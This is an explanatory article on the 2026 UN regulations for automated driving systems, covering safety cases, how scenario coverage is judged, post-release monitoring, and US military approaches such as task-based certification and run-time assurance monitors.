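In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for automated driving. They apply to vehicles that can perform the whole driving task within an ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules have two legal forms with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and it binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to use it.

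UN Regulation No. 185 has been adopted but is not yet in force. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it on 24 June and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put entry into force about a month after the June vote, which conflicts with that timetable.

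Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, show that its test environments are credible, and monitor its vehicles after release. It must also show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's delegate told WP.29 in March that the rules rely on these duties more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

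That approach may be hard to reconcile with the strict objectivity that US law requires, because two competent assessors could disagree about whether a safety case is good enough. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked whether the draft conflicted with existing US standards, and explained that a country that cannot adopt a global regulation tells WP.29 why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and is taking comments until July 2027.

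China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). In January, its delegate had told the UN working group that China's rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

### What "reasonable coverage" means

Under Regulation No. 185, assessors may accept a safety case without complete coverage, but only if the tests provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, which quotes the relevant clauses. These conditions include those at and beyond the edges of the ODD. The manufacturer must describe the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that its coverage was reasonable.

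The method has to produce three kinds of situation. In a nominal situation, such as following another car in light traffic, nothing is wrong. In a critical situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out, the car has to act promptly to avoid or soften a crash. In a failure situation, part of the car, such as a camera, has stopped working. The manufacturer must use recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation to find these situations. Recordings contain only events that have already happened, experts can describe only situations they have thought of, and random variation explores only the factors that somebody put in the generator.

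A manufacturer might measure coverage by counting combinations of road type, weather and manoeuvre, and set a target of 95 percent. The clauses that Foretellix quotes don't set a numerical target or list what to count, so two manufacturers could both report 95 percent after very different amounts of testing. The rule does require them to disclose the denominator, so an assessor can at least ask why it leaves out a factor.

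Changing a definition can also change that denominator. In May 2026, experts at the UN working group considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals among "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The group postponed the decision. If the definition changes, a manufacturer may have to add many situations to its list, which could lower its coverage score even if the car stays the same.

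### Virtual, track and road tests together

Assessors must judge whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough for the safety case. This is sensible because each kind of test makes up for weaknesses in the others.

Combined coverage from simulation, track and road tests depends on whether the simulator is realistic. Suppose a manufacturer lists 20 conditions, 14 dry and six rainy. It tests all 20 in simulation and some of them on a track or road, including two of the rainy ones. Combined coverage is 100 percent. If the assessor then finds that the simulator's rain is unrealistic, the virtual tests count only for the 14 dry conditions. With the two rainy conditions tested on the track or road, coverage falls to 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. An assessment of the simulator, perhaps under ISO/PAS 34506, can therefore affect measured coverage more than another million simulated miles.

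The clauses that Foretellix quotes allow manufacturers to measure coverage both by the scenarios tested and by the driving abilities the car demonstrates. The difference matters in closed-loop tests, where the car may avoid the situation the tester set up and so never demonstrate the ability it was meant to test.

Foretellix concludes that, under the regulation, "miles driven is not evidence". This claim is stronger than the clauses it quotes support, because road tests are one of the three kinds of test that assessors consider. But assessors are unlikely to accept mileage without an account of what the car encountered. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading.

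Assessors also run some tests themselves. A European Commission proposal suggests that they base these on the system's ODD, its design and the claims in the safety case, and that some can be virtual (GlobalAutoRegs). Such tests are good at exposing careless or dishonest evidence but poor at finding rare failures. If 2 percent of a manufacturer's reported passes are really failures, 50 randomly chosen tests have a 64 percent chance of revealing at least one. If the share is 0.1 percent, the chance is only 5 percent. Assessors may do better by targeting the weakest part of the safety case than by choosing tests at random.

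The assessment rules may change. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It asked whether countries should keep, simplify or remove section 8, which contains the assessment provisions (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Judging by Foretellix's clause numbers, section 8 includes the joint assessment of coverage and the "reasonable coverage" criterion for accepting a safety case. If section 8 were removed and those clauses were not moved elsewhere, manufacturers would still have to explain their coverage, but assessors would have fewer criteria for judging it.

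### Four ways to judge coverage, none enough alone

On 30 April 2026, the European Commission proposed wording to explain the clause on combined coverage. Under this wording, assessors could judge coverage by the operating environment, the car's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario, compliance with the rules of the road, and how these four depend on each other (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). According to a footnote, none of the four can robustly document coverage alone.

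Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why. Austin's streets were part of its operating environment, its cars could stop for a bus, and a stopped school bus was a familiar type of scenario. A tester could have covered the environment, the car's abilities and the scenario types and still missed the failure. It appears only when the car is checked against the rules of the road, which require it to stay stopped until the bus has finished loading or unloading.

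The dependencies between listed items matter as much as the items themselves. Suppose a manufacturer lists five environments, six competencies, eight types of scenario and four groups of traffic rules. Each test can include one item from every list, so eight tests could cover all 23 items. But the items form 5 × 6 × 8 × 4 = 960 combinations, and even if only a quarter of those make sense, eight tests would cover about 3 percent of the remaining 240.

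The Commission also proposed an explanation of the clause on choosing scenarios. Its revised text encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many, but no longer refers to statistical methods for deciding sample size (GlobalAutoRegs). This gives manufacturers flexibility where the right number depends on the vehicle's use, but it also removes one of the few ways an assessor could have challenged a number as too small.

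The four bases are not yet final. The UN working group reviewed the draft guidance in September and sent a revised version to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)). The published summary of the version dated 13 November mentions test environments and the structure of safety cases, but not the four bases (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). With or without them, the guidance adds no new obligations. If both documents keep to their timetables, Regulation No. 185 will have been in force for more than a month before countries agree on how to interpret it.

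Countries are also still discussing learned systems, and Japan has collected governments' and companies' views on end-to-end driving systems. The common view was that the framework of Regulation No. 185 generally applies to them and that they need no special treatment (GlobalAutoRegs). That view is reasonable for the duty to present a safety case, but less so for the coverage targets inside it. All four end-to-end systems that Li and colleagues tested failed some easier cases after passing harder ones. With such a system, passing a test is therefore evidence about fewer untested cases, so a coverage target that is adequate for a more predictable design may be too low.

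In October, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through manufacturers' internal processes for handling data, testing and changes, so that manufacturers would not need a new approval each time they update a model. Regulators could hardly keep up if they had to approve updates every few weeks. But the proposal would leave the manufacturer's own regression tests as the main protection against new mistakes introduced by retraining.

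### The EU regulation and the experiment on public roads

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets performance requirements and tests for fully automated vehicles, and requires the manufacturer to show in documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. An amendment in March 2026 extended the rules beyond dual-mode vehicles, which a person can also drive, and brought them closer to the UN framework.

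The two frameworks differ in how much they rely on listed tests. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, objected that the tests in the draft EU regulation concentrated on other vehicles and did too little to cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns (ETSC). With any official list, a manufacturer can pass every test even if the list omits something important. The UN rules require manufacturers to cover their own ODD, which for a city taxi includes cyclists. But each manufacturer writes its own list of tests, and outsiders may never see it.

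The EU framework addresses coverage in guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) on applying the regulation. JRC's *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2025) deals with testing and the ODD, and another volume has appendices on scenario coverage and safety targets (JRC). The UN regulation makes coverage metrics and targets part of the safety case.

Eriksson argued in November 2026 that the EU regulation extends the experiment onto public roads. This is a serious objection to any approval system that relies on safety cases and later monitoring, because if the regulator accepts incomplete testing, the first years of service will also be a test involving pedestrians who have not agreed to take part.

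Nobody can run a complete test before release, and a developer who tried to drive RAND's 275 million miles first would do most of that driving on public roads, where it would put people at risk. Approval should instead depend on the size of the first fleet, how fast it may grow, and who can stop it, so that few people are at risk while the evidence is still thin.

### What monitoring can and cannot add

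Monitoring after release reduces what earlier tests have to prove. The tests need to show that the vehicle is safe enough for limited initial use, and service records can then show whether it is safe enough for wider use. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, similarly describes the rules themselves as a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology.

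Finding unknown faults after deployment is much safer with a small fleet. Suppose a car has an unknown fault that causes a dangerous event once in 100,000 miles, and each car drives 200 miles a day. A fleet of 100 cars will have such an event about every five days. If the company needs 30 days to find and repair the cause, about six more events will happen during that time. With 10,000 cars, the company would learn of the fault within hours, but about 600 more events would happen during the 30-day repair unless it took the cars off the road.

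Monitoring also depends on someone recognising the event. A count of crashes would have missed the school bus violations that the Austin district recorded. Regulators therefore want indicators that give earlier warnings. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on two of them, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision at current speeds. The research used recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. An analyst comparing a random crash with a random stretch of normal driving would correctly rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 percent of the time using the gap, and about 83 percent of the time using the time left before a collision.

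These results are useful for rear-end conflicts, but crashes are so rare that even a good indicator will mostly flag harmless moments. The recordings also come from human drivers. Neither indicator would flag a driverless car that drove past a school bus's extended stop arm, because the car would keep a safe gap and a long time to collision.

Manufacturers have the considerable burden of logging the right data, investigating events that caused no harm, reporting them and using the results to update their tests. The UN working group has set up a task force on exchanging scenario information. If companies share what they find, they could test for events that surprised another company before those events happen again.

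### Certifying a military system for one task at a time

Military testers have less chance to learn from daily service than operators of a taxi fleet, because a military vehicle may spend years in storage and exercises before it meets the enemy it was built for. The US Department of Defense (DoD) therefore tries other ways to limit what tests have to prove, including task-based certification, run-time assurance and continued testing after acceptance.

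Under task-based certification, testers approve a system for particular tasks, much as a pilot qualifies separately for night flying or refuelling in the air. They might certify a driverless truck to carry supplies along a surveyed road in daylight, and leave off-road driving and casualty evacuation for later. They then need coverage only for the conditions of that task. A commander also learns from the certificate what the truck may do, which is more useful than a label of "safe" or "unsafe".

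The new burden is to keep the system within the limits of its certificate. Crews found a new use for the GBU-12 bomb when they needed one, and a commander under pressure may likewise use an autonomous truck for a task it wasn't certified to do. Tasks can also interfere with each other. A truck that passes separate tests for following a convoy and avoiding obstacles may still fail when an obstacle separates it from the convoy. Weyuker made the same point about software components. Ten tasks give 45 pairs to test, and more if the order matters.

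### A simpler system that can take over

Run-time assurance is designed for cases where testers may never understand the main software well enough to trust it. A simpler monitor checks that software's behavior and switches control to a simple backup before the system leaves a safe region, as in Koopman and Wagner's proposal for driving software.

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must not cross a boundary, and a monitor can hand control to a backup that brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the drone needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone travels another 10 metres, and its estimate of its own position may be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor therefore has to hand over control at least 65 metres from the boundary. Testers do not need to know why the learned controller flew towards the boundary, because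 the same rule applies whatever the reason.

This can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the learned controller heads for the boundary no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail no more than once in 10,000 such events. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the drone crosses the boundary at most once in 10 million hours. Showing that directly with 95 percent confidence would take 30 million hours without a crossing. Testers can instead support each of the two figures with 95 percent confidence by running the controller for 3,000 hours without an approach to the boundary and testing the backup 30,000 times without a failure. They can then be at least 90 percent confident that both figures hold.

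The calculation fails if the controller and the monitor share a weakness. Suppose one approach in 100 happens because the satellite navigation signal is wrong, and the monitor uses the same signal. The monitor will then compute a position inside the boundary and won't intervene. The drone will cross about once in 100,000 hours, 100 times as often as calculated. An adversary who jams or fakes the signal could cause crossings far more often. Testers have to look for such shared causes, and developers may have to give the monitor its own sensors.

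They also have to test the handover from every speed, height and angle at which it might happen. A monitor can also step in too readily. In a corridor 120 metres wide, the drone is never more than 60 metres from the nearest edge, so a monitor that takes over within 65 metres of an edge would never let the learned controller fly at that speed. The team would have to slow the drone down, improve its brakes or accept a larger risk.

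Run-time assurance works best for limits that engineers can write as a simple rule, such as a boundary, a minimum height or a distance from other aircraft. It helps little when safety depends on interpreting a scene. A simple monitor cannot classify the people beside a road as soldiers or farmers, so testers still need direct evidence about the learned component that does.

### Testing after acceptance

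Most testing of a conventional vehicle ends around acceptance, when the armed forces take it over from its developer, unless someone later modifies it. DoD expects testing of an autonomous vehicle to continue after that, because the software, the missions and the enemy's tactics will all change. Tests before acceptance therefore only have to justify using the first version for its first tasks, and later tests can add to or reduce the tasks it is certified for.

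Continued testing needs money, ranges and staff for as long as the system is in service. Units also have to record what their vehicles do in exercises, including near misses that nobody has to report today. Someone also needs the authority to withdraw a certificate when an update fails its tests, even if a unit in the field depends on the system.

Military exercises cannot fill gaps in testing as fully as daily service does for a taxi fleet. Troops who play the enemy use the tricks they know, and they avoid some dangerous ones for safety. A real enemy can study the system, find a weakness and exploit it in every copy on the same day, before testers can add that situation to the tests.
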